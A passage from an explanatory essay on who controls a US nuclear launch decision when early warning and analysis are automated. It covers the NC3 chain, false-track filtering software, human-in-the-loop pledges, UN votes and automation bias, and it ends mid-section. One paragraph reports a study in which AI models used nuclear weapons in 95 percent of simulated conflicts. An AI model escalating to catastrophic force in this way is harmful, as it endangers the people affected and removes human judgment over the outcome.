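# Who controls a nuclear launch decision when detection and analysis are automated

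## From sensor signal to launch order: which steps are automated

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, links and procedures that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president may order those forces to fire. The National Security Council put that rule in writing in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president need not consult anyone or get anyone's agreement, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King’s Weapons*, a 2025 study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank.

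During a possible attack, infrared sensors on satellites register heat, software separates rocket plumes from other heat sources, officers in command centers judge what is left, and the president receives a summary of their judgment over a secure line. The president can also draw on the state of relations with the other country, intelligence about its leaders, and the advice of whoever has managed to join the call. But the president knows almost nothing about the attack itself that a machine has not already selected.

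Writers disagree about whether a person in that position still controls the outcome. Some think control stays with anyone who can refuse to launch. Others think the automated analysis has in practice settled the matter before the president hears of it, or that control has passed to the people who designed the system and decided how much evidence should trigger a warning. All of these views rely on claims about what machines do between the first sensor signal and the order, and about how much time that leaves.

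### The American chain

A president can start the launch process unprompted, with no deadline for deciding. Automation matters most when the military starts it by alerting the president to a possible attack.

The chain starts with the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a constellation of satellites that detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations process the satellites' data and send the results to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command give their commanders an initial confidence assessment, a judgment of how likely it is that missiles are headed for the United States.

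The staff then hold a telephone conference that expands in stages. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the staff bring in advisers to confirm what is happening, then more senior people, then, if necessary, the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the intermediate steps and call the president a few minutes after launch.

Radars at five sites (in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts) could detect intercontinental missiles as they climb into view, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. Radar and infrared sensing work on different principles, so a fault or an unusual effect of sunlight that produces a false reading in one is unlikely to produce the same reading in the other. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 modernization, describes the requirement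 for independent kinds of evidence as a way to minimize false positives. Hays also suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, so the call may come before the radar evidence does.

Once the president wants to discuss a nuclear response, staff open a formal decision conference. The commander of Strategic Command would probably brief the options, which planners have prepared in advance and listed in the "black book" that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry, so planners shortened it to a version that a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a breakfast menu. The president may reject every option, do nothing, or ask for a new option, though Strategic Command could build only a small one in a crisis.

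To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card to prove who is speaking. The Pentagon command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes, enter the number of the strike plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Missiles in silos can launch two minutes after the order arrives and those on submarines after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them after launch.

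### Launch under attack and the clock

Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for hypersonic weapons or missiles fired from submarines. Knight-Boyle cites experts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Even in a thirty-minute flight, the radars report at about minute ten, and the command center and silo crews need about three minutes at the end. That leaves about seventeen minutes to assess the radar data, find the president and the advisers, move to a secure location, hold the briefing and make the decision. If the warning lasts only a few minutes, there is not enough time for all of these steps. Ronald Reagan wrote of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope" and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time.

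The deadline comes from the option of launch under attack, which means launching after warning of incoming missiles but before they land. (Hays uses the phrase more narrowly, for a launch after the first detonations, and calls a launch on warning alone "launch on tactical warning.") Silos sit at fixed, known locations, so if an attacker aims at them, the missiles inside must launch before the warheads arrive or risk being destroyed. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and the analyst Tom Collina argue in *The Button* that American policy drives a president toward launch under attack for this reason.

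Submarines at sea are under no such pressure, because the attacker does not know where they are, and commanders can send bombers into the air and call them back. A president prepared to lose the silo missiles could therefore wait to see whether anything lands. Hays calls this riding out the attack, and notes that the United States deliberately does not say whether it would do so. So the ten minutes are partly a result of policy. But as long as presidents want the option of launching the silo missiles before they are hit, they need people or machines to sort the evidence very fast, and they have little time to question the result.

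### Four stages, and who does the work in each

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, divided automation into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Their scheme is still the handiest way to describe a launch system. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system as a whole is "automated." In the American launch chain, the degree of automation varies widely from stage to stage.

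| Stage | Step in the launch chain | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Satellites register heat, radars register objects in flight | Nearly all of it | Operate the sensors |
| Information analysis | Telling missiles from clutter, tracking them, estimating where they will land, judging whether this is an attack | Sorting, tracking, estimating | Give the confidence assessment, weigh it against other intelligence |
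| Decision selection | Drawing up strike options, choosing one or none | Support for planners | Planners and lawyers prepare the options, the president chooses |
| Action implementation | Encoding, sending, checking and carrying out the order | Encryption, transmission, missile targeting and flight | Authenticate the order, turn the keys |

These steps overlap somewhat. A program that discards false tracks is analyzing data, but it also determines what an operator sees, which is part of acquisition. Upstream automation is a convenient general term for automating everything before the launch decision, including how screens and briefings present the evidence.

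The table shows who acts but not who is in control, which two further terms help describe. Formal authority is the legal or procedural right to order or refuse a launch. A president who rejects every option in the black book is exercising it. Effective control is the power to make the outcome follow one's own informed judgment, including by refusing to launch when the machine is wrong. A president who orders a strike in response to a false warning, with no way to find out that it is false, has formal authority but lacks effective control.

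Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own search and judgment. For example, a warning officer might report high confidence because the software did, without looking at the radar data. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress make such over-trust more likely. A nuclear alert involves all three. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

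Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake that result from relying on automation. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output despite evidence against it, as when a commander reports an attack flagged by satellite software while working radars on the flight path detect no missiles. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when an operator overlooks a real launch because a filter has removed its track from the screen.

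### What machines already do

Computers have been part of early warning from the start. Hays traces their use back to SAGE, a 1950s air defense network that used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors toward bombers. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose construction began in 1957, used automated signal processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered radar returns, which operators could not do unaided. By the 1970s, the satellites of the Defense Support Program automatically recognized infrared signatures to distinguish missile plumes from the background. Early warning of intercontinental missiles has therefore always relied mainly on machines, rather than people, to sort possible missiles from other signals.

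These programs followed rules that engineers wrote down. A machine learning program instead derives its own criteria from examples, and its designers may not be able to say exactly what those criteria are. It is hard to establish how far machine learning has already entered the warning system, and the sources seem to contradict each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop that February at which thirty officials, academics and policy analysts agreed that AI is already used in parts of the system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems.

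Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. The workshop summary classifies rule-based programs, such as those that fuse data from several command centers for early warning, as "classic AI." It says only that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning, and that it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI. Hays wrote in January 2026 that Washington had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Together, these sources suggest that rule-based automation is used throughout American early warning, while machine learning is somewhere between research and operational use.

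The best-documented case is a filter for false missile tracks. In the official Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or about five real events a month. These tracks appear on an operator's screen, and hardly any go further up the chain. The new software compares dozens of features, such as speed, altitude and motion, with logs of past tracks. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and discarded no real events.

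The result is impressive, but the zero misses are weaker evidence than they seem. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched the monthly figures, only about 83 were, and a filter that misses three or four percent of real tracks could plausibly miss none of 83. The logs also could not include a nuclear attack on the United States, the event for which the system exists. A large attack would produce many tracks, and the filter would have to drop all of them for the attack to go unnoticed, so a single missile is the harder case.

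Anita McCorvey, who led the project, said it aimed to reduce what operators must read, evaluate and understand "so that all they have to do is make the final decision." Sparing operators thousands of false tracks a month is reasonable, but in her description the steps before the decision are automated, and operators begin to exercise judgment only after the software has finished.

It is less clear whether the filter is in service. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that the contractor, Northrop Grumman, expected operational use at the SBIRS ground stations in 2025. In November 2026, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still wrote of what the software could do "if successful." Agahi describes current warning as semi-automated, with human operators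 interpreting the incoming data.

The Space Force is also replacing the ground software with a system called FORGE, which processes missile-warning data from old and new satellites in one place. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes the second installment as faster, more accurate and "more automated," which need not mean machine learning. According to FORGE's developer, SciTec (2025), a warning squadron in Colorado accepted that installment on September 23, 2025. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, writes that by early 2027 FORGE will support the squadron responsible for the round-the-clock warning mission.

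Officials there also look forward to matching satellite detections with ground radar data inside FORGE. That would speed up the comparison, but the same software might then process both, so a single programming error could corrupt both readings even though the sensors rely on different physics. The risk would be smaller if the radars kept a separate path to the command centers.

### What officials plan

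Plans for automation also cover decision selection, a later step in the chain. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects statements by the responsible generals. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, announced that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools." A month later Cotton explained that when a president asked for something that was not ready, Strategic Command had to promise an answer in a couple of hours, and that he would like to promise options in a couple of minutes. Cotton also denied wanting a computer like the one that runs the missiles in the film *WarGames*, and listed more modest uses, such as processing surveillance data and tracking the status of American forces.

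Software that reports how many submarines are at sea belongs to information analysis, but software that helps draft a strike option in two minutes shapes the options the president chooses from. That speed leaves little time for the legal and military review that new options now receive. The generals also promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. The workshop participants ranked planning and decision support among the riskier uses of AI. They knew of no American guidance for assessing such proposals, and some feared that AI analysis would rush leaders when it was supposed to give them time.

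Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed using AI at the end of the chain to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. A fault in this step, action implementation, could delay or lose an order, but would not by itself change what the president believes about the attack.

A more ambitious upstream project has only reached the call for bids. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, published *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for software that fuses radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must display new data within five seconds and attach a confidence score to each alert. The alerts are meant for workflows in which analysts approve each step, workflows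 that people only supervise, or fully automated ones. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the software as an aid to missile defense, and nothing in the request ties it to nuclear warning. It could still affect a nuclear decision. Shanahan worries most about AI in neighboring systems, such as intelligence analysis, whose products reach nuclear decision-makers who may not know that AI helped produce them.

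Other signs of interest provide less evidence about the launch decision. The Air Force wants AI to make sense of Minuteman III maintenance records scattered over some 60 systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites advertisements from General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin for AI engineers to work at Strategic Command as evidence that AI is spreading through nuclear command. The advertisements show that contractors are hiring, but not what the engineers will build.

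Outside the United States, the public record is much thinner. The best-known case is the Soviet system Perimeter. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it would have let a duty crew in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if sensors registered nuclear explosions and the links to the leadership had been lost. The specialists at the 2025 workshop had little public information on China. They thought its military was moving toward "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralized command, but could not say what that meant for nuclear warning. They observed that each government assumes the other is pursuing AI for its nuclear forces, and they feared that in a crisis one side would assume its adversary had connected early warning directly to launch.

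## The view that whoever can refuse to launch keeps control

On this view, automating detection and analysis does not change who controls a launch, because nothing fires until a person orders it, and that person can refuse. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, defends this view in the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *Nukes and AI*, arguing that "pressing the button must stay with the president." But McGuire also calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) profoundly wrong, because AI should make early warning much better.

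General Cotton took the same position before the Senate in 2025, saying that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up decisions but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes that testimony with approval in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Peters wants war planners to consult AI forecasts of how an enemy would react, as one input among several, while people keep all authority over targets and courses of action.

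### What governments have promised

The Pentagon adopted its definition of a "human in the loop" in 2012. A machine with a human in the loop does not attack unless that person acts, whereas one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless someone stops it.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a U.S. advisory body, recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorize nuclear use. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, proposed a similar pledge at the White House that year, and recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea weird. The pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of U.S. nuclear policy, almost because the officials "had bigger fish to fry."

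All five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty have since made a statement of this kind, as have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists these statements but includes none from Israel or North Korea. The main statements differ considerably in which steps they cover.

| Text | Operative words | Steps covered |
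|---|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | None named |
| Joint US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human in the loop during "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
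| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| Section 1638, US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | None named |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision only |
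| US report to the treaty's review conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing the decision and carrying it out |

The understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is among the narrowest, because a country could automate every step before and after the decision and still honor it. On the podcast with McGuire, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, would not call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, which he considers a win by the standards of US–China diplomacy.

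In Section 1638, a statute, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the posture review, because it seems to require a person at each point of execution, including any theater commander to whom a president had delegated a decision. But the principle does not cover the steps before the decision, where Vaddi notes that Congress encouraged the use of AI to combine sensor data and intelligence.

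The joint paper and the posture review do cover those earlier steps, because they promise human involvement in *informing* the decision. Taken literally, this would require people to help sort satellite and radar signals, which machines have done since the 1950s. The three governments presumably mean something weaker, for example that officers review the software's output before it goes to the president. According to the fact sheet, governments have agreed on no definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations. The Trump administration's May 2026 report kept "informing" but dropped "all actions critical to," perhaps only for brevity. Read strictly, though, the old wording required a person at every critical action, while a single officer somewhere in the warning chain would satisfy the new wording.

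The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep humans involved in informing a launch decision as well as in making it. In doing so, they have conceded that control depends partly on how information reaches the president or prime minister. If the ability to refuse were enough for control, they would need to protect only the decision.

AI is moving into that work. In remarks published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of Strategic Command, who in March 2026 called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast data streams. Strategic Command has duties besides nuclear warning, so it is unclear which data streams the commander meant.

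### The votes at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers every step in the table and more. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use on their own. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 115 votes to 8, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

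The final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported a demand for human control, though seven of them had promised some form of it or soon would. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, Washington, London and Paris objected because the text left out the possible benefits of AI for NC3. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The Western objection fits McGuire's position well, since these governments will promise that a person decides but want to stay free to automate the steps before that decision.

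The resolution is not legally binding. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session, but the nuclear powers have not moved closer to a common rule. Disputes stymied the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep those weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the parties' meeting, according to an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

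### The last person who can stop it

The simplest argument for the view is that any launch happens partly because the president did not refuse. Whatever level of confidence the software reports in an attack, the missiles stay in their silos until the president gives the order, and the president can refuse until the last moment. The president does not have to overrule the software, since doing nothing is enough to prevent a launch.

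McGuire adds that keeping the president in this position has only a small downside, a "very stressful few minutes," and that plans already exist for the president's death. In McGuire's view, removing the human would add a large risk for almost no benefit. McGuire says the Soviet Union built Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system, because its leaders did not trust their own people to fire, a problem McGuire thinks the United States does not have.

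Some defenders also predict that leaders will use their right to refuse. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much to follow a machine's advice against it, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with one person, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. The commentary treats the Biden–Xi understanding as easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered handing over the decision.

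This is plausible when a leader knows that advice comes from a machine, but warnings do not usually arrive that way. A president too proud to follow a chatbot's recommendation to launch might well accept a general's report of high confidence that an attack is under way, even if the general's confidence came from software.

The argument from causes has a similar gap. A judge who signs a search warrant on forged evidence is the last person who could have stopped the search, but the forger chose whose house the police would enter. The judge had formal authority and was responsible for checking the evidence. Whether the judge had effective control depends on whether the judge could have discovered the forgery.

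Another worry is that the person who can refuse to launch might fail to do so. Senior policymakers interviewed by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt for *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (Clingendael Spectator, 2021) were clear that people would always make launch decisions. Onderco and Zutt thought the policymakers were uncritical in their confidence, because behavioral research finds that people facing losses sometimes seek risk. That is a good reason to worry about who holds the office, but a leader who launches recklessly on accurate information still controls the outcome.

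### Advisers and instruments that nobody can check

Defenders can also point out that leaders have always relied on information they cannot verify. Presidents do not inspect satellite data themselves. They trust officers, who trust technicians, who trust equipment that other people built. If such dependence were enough to destroy control, no head of state would have controlled any large military decision. It would be odd to conclude that leaders lack control only now, because a program has replaced some of the technicians.

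Delegation does not end responsibility either. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes, and expects them to write similar rules for autonomous systems. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that neither armed forces nor businesses have normally required direct human control of tasks they hand to machines.

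Relying on a staff differs from relying on software in ways that matter for control. A president can ask officers why they believe something and listen for hesitation. Officers can also disagree with each other, and those trained in different places will probably make somewhat different mistakes, while copies of one program will all make the same mistake at once. A defender of this view could answer that a good system shows its evidence and that rushed officers also repeat each other.

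Another, less comfortable reply is that presidents may never have had much effective control over a launch under attack, as Reagan's complaint about having six minutes to interpret a radar blip suggests. If so, the comparison with the past shows only that automation has not taken control away from presidents, who had little to begin with.

The argument from accuracy is stronger. Kahn gives the example of a Navy fighter, the F/A-18, being catapulted off a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and the manual instructs pilots to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. Pilots who grab the stick make a crash more likely. Keeping still is the best way for pilots to do what they want, which is to get safely into the air, so it would be strange to say that they lose control by trusting the computer. By the same reasoning, a president who accepts a warning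 from a very reliable system is exercising good judgment, like a doctor who accepts a lab result.

How far this applies to nuclear warning depends on the instrument's track record. Navy pilots have made enough catapult launches to show that the computer does better. Missile-warning software can build such a record on single launches but, as with the false-track filter, not on a mass attack. The RSIS commentary says more generally that data for testing AI in NC3 are scarce, and that a system may do well in simulations and then struggle in real operations. The case for trusting the machine is therefore good for detecting a missile launch but much weaker for judging whether a nuclear war has started.

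### What a forecast leaves undecided

Even with a perfect warning system, a president would still have to decide what to do. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a wider argument about this in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*. They argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheap. When something becomes cheap, the things people need to use it become more valuable, as cheap printers raised the demand for ink. Prediction needs data and judgment, which they define as deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Greater use of AI in war should therefore make people more important. They also warn that good data and clear judgment are often missing in war, and that enemies will try to attack both.

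A launch decision depends on both the probability that the attack is real and how the president weighs the harm of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a reported attack is real. Let *F* be the extra harm from launching instead of waiting if the report is false, and *W* the extra harm from waiting instead of launching if it is true. Launching does less harm on average only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *W*). Suppose one president thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 99 times as bad as losing the silo missiles, which gives a threshold of 99 percent. Another president who thinks it only nine times as bad has a threshold of 90 percent. If the system reports a 95 percent probability of attack, the first should wait and the second should launch, because they weigh the harms differently.

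Vaddi makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that nuclear use is "inherently a political decision" and that if it were only a matter of calculation, governments could have fed the war plan into a computer long ago.

But the formula also shows the weakness of the argument. If the true probability is 10 percent and the system reports 99.5 percent, both presidents launch, including the very cautious one. A president's judgment can be very valuable and still have no effect on the result, because the president applies it to whatever number the system reports.

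Peters's proposal runs into this problem at a later stage. Peters imagines a model that predicts how China would respond to a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan. It estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters concludes that if AI can predict such things better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them."

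That may be true, but it would be hard to verify. A weather service can check its 10 percent forecasts against hundreds of days, but nobody can check the Guam estimate that way, so a planner cannot know whether it should have been 1 percent or 40. Peters also cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts, and takes it as a reason to keep the decision away from computers. A model that predicts how Chinese leaders would behave also has to simulate leaders in a crisis, so the same tendency might distort its forecasts.

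### Where the saved minutes would go

The remaining argument is that automation can give a president more time. Vaddi suggests that faster detection and analysis might let a president decide more prudently whether to attack at once, ride out the incoming strike or do something else. Onderco and Zutt likewise think a well-functioning AI adviser could provide more accurate information in less time and reduce the risk of human error.

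Software can speed up the analysis of radar data, but it cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. In a thirty-minute attack, the radar evidence still arrives around minute ten. If officers needed four minutes to compare the radar tracks with the satellite data and a program did it in one, the president would have three more of the roughly seventeen remaining minutes. Three more minutes would be a large improvement in an attack that left the president only six.

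The president might not get the three minutes that automation saves. Kimball warns that the speed AI makes possible could displace human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. Commanders could use the time to prepare more options, or the government could come to expect a faster answer. Cotton promised in testimony to "accelerate decision-making," which is different from giving the decision-maker longer to think. An official rule reserving the saved time for the president would address this worry, but none of the pledges contains one.

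Adversaries can also shorten the time available for a decision. Hypersonic glide weapons leave little warning because they maneuver around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them, according to AI Frontiers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October 2026 that the "margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow," including in the nuclear domain.

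### Refusing on what grounds

Most of these difficulties come from the objection that a right to refuse is worth little to someone with no grounds for refusing. Kahn, who defends reliance on accurate machines, also thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security. Putting a person in front of a machine does not reduce its risks if the person cannot judge its output.

Defenders of the view reply that other people can also check a warning before the president decides. An officer at a warning center can compare the satellite alert with radar and call the site to ask about faults. The commanders at NORAD and Strategic Command can report low confidence. The president can ask what the radars show and wait for the answer. Vaddi stresses that the system no longer depends on one brave officer deciding that an alarm must be false, because its designers have tried to keep anyone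 from being in that position. People have rejected false alarms on several occasions.

Asking for confirmation works only if the evidence comes from a source other than the system in doubt and arrives before the deadline. If the officer, the commander and the president all look at the output of the same software, they will all get the same answer. All of these checks happen before the order. Launch crews authenticate the message, but they have no evidence about the attack, and McGuire is confident that they would obey.

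A president can refuse to launch without weighing any evidence by deciding in advance never to launch on warning alone. A president who does this will not start a war over a false alarm, however convincing, and so keeps control over the worst mistake even when detection and analysis are automated. But this policy gives up the option of launch under attack. A president who wants to keep that option must be able to tell a true warning from a false one within minutes, which the right to refuse does not ensure.

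## The view that automated analysis settles the decision beforehand

The right to refuse to launch helps a president only if the evidence contains reasons for doubt. Many writers on AI and nuclear weapons think automated analysis can remove those reasons before the president hears of an attack. The president can then still choose whether to launch, but the information available makes only one choice look sensible.

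### The claim and its holders

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that people who rely on automated warning could end up "surrendering their judgment to the system in a crisis." One of their examples is the Patriot shootings of 2003, in which US Army missile crews had the final say over firing and still shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and his colleagues still think software could reduce false alarms, get orders through jammed communications and give leaders more time, depending on its design and on the training and habits of the people who use it.

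In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) raised the warning as a question for the Pentagon: does a person satisfy the "human in the loop" rule by merely delivering an algorithm's recommendation to carry out a nuclear strike, or must that person understand the data and reach their own judgment? In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, including for operations in Iran. The claim therefore describes today's rule-based warning software, but for newer AI it is still a forecast.

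The international politics scholars Erskine and Miller (2026) look at decisions to go to war more generally in *Computer says, “war”*. They expect AI to become an input to these decisions, perhaps the dominant one. Leaders could formally stay in the loop while "merely endorsing" outputs they can neither understand nor check.

Kimball (2026) also argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, partly because an algorithm may draw up the options given to commanders under pressure. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* notes that the phrase once described a person who would "verify and analyze the information" from the warning systems as well as make the launch decision. By that standard, a president who only answers yes or no to a finished assessment is not fully in the loop.

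These writers argue that as machines do more of the analysis, people become less likely to catch mistakes in it, though none of them thinks a machine can make refusal impossible.

### How the analysis gets ahead of the decision

Automated analysis first selects what people will see. Psychologists have found that people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect whatever is missing, a habit Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is." *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) uses this habit to explain why people go along with automated advice. An officer who sees five tracks on a screen will probably think about those tracks and not about a sensor that detected nothing.

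Selective reporting can also distort leaders' picture of a threat over years. During the Cold War, the KGB built VRYAN, a computer program meant to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. Horowitz and colleagues recount that intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted what the leaders already believed. The program turned those data into assessments that strengthened the belief. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made a calculated result more credible to them.

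The next step is labeling what the sensors detected. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, who judged it a false alarm. His screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike." The satellite had measured a flash of light, and Horowitz and colleagues argue that displaying "flash" would have reduced the risk of automation bias, though it would have left the officer more to interpret. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects a missile being fueled. It could display "fueling" or "preparing to launch," which is already a conclusion. An analyst who reads "fueling" is more likely to look for further information.

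The system then attaches a confidence level to the name. Petrov's system gave its warning the highest level. As with the false-track filter, there is no real surprise attack to test such ratings against, and Horowitz and colleagues worry that years of good peacetime performance could lull leaders into trusting them anyway. Even with a well-tested system, leaders cannot tell from its high average accuracy whether a given output is one of the rare errors.

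The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that current military systems are faster, more opaque and more confident in their outputs than Petrov's console. It makes this claim about all nine nuclear-armed states, which goes well beyond what the public record on most of them supports.

Analysis also takes time, even when it is meant to save time. A program that compares radar tracks with satellite data in one minute instead of four saves the president three minutes only if everyone accepts the result. If officers then repeat the comparison by hand, the process takes five minutes and the president has one minute less than before. Amoroso and colleagues make this objection to the idea that AI gains time in nuclear warning. They add that opaque software slows checking, because people need some idea of why it produced an output to judge that output. Officers could start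 their own comparison when the program does, but then the program would save no time.

Superiors can make the shortage of time worse. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on anonymous Israeli sources, about software that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. These officers were under pressure from their commanders, not from an incoming missile, and the sources said the commanders judged them by how many targets they produced.

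### Who gets the blame

Once the machine has made a recommendation, anyone who disagrees has to justify doing so. Operators who override it will take the blame if they are wrong, as Amoroso and colleagues note, while those who accept a bad recommendation can blame the software. A warning officer who dismisses a real attack has failed at the main task of the job, but one who passes on a false alarm can point to what the screen showed. That officer can also expect someone higher up to catch the mistake, which nobody will do if everyone in the chain reasons this way.

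The president has no superior to rely on, and a wrong launch would start a nuclear war, so blame probably matters less at the top. It could still affect what information reaches the president. Much also depends on which mistake a government fears more. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman which found that Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. An officer who doubted a warning would probably find it harder to make that case in Beijing than in Washington.

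### Losing the evidence

Suppose satellite software reports five missiles with high confidence, but radars that should have detected them by now show nothing. The warning officer can lose the benefit of the radar evidence in three ways.

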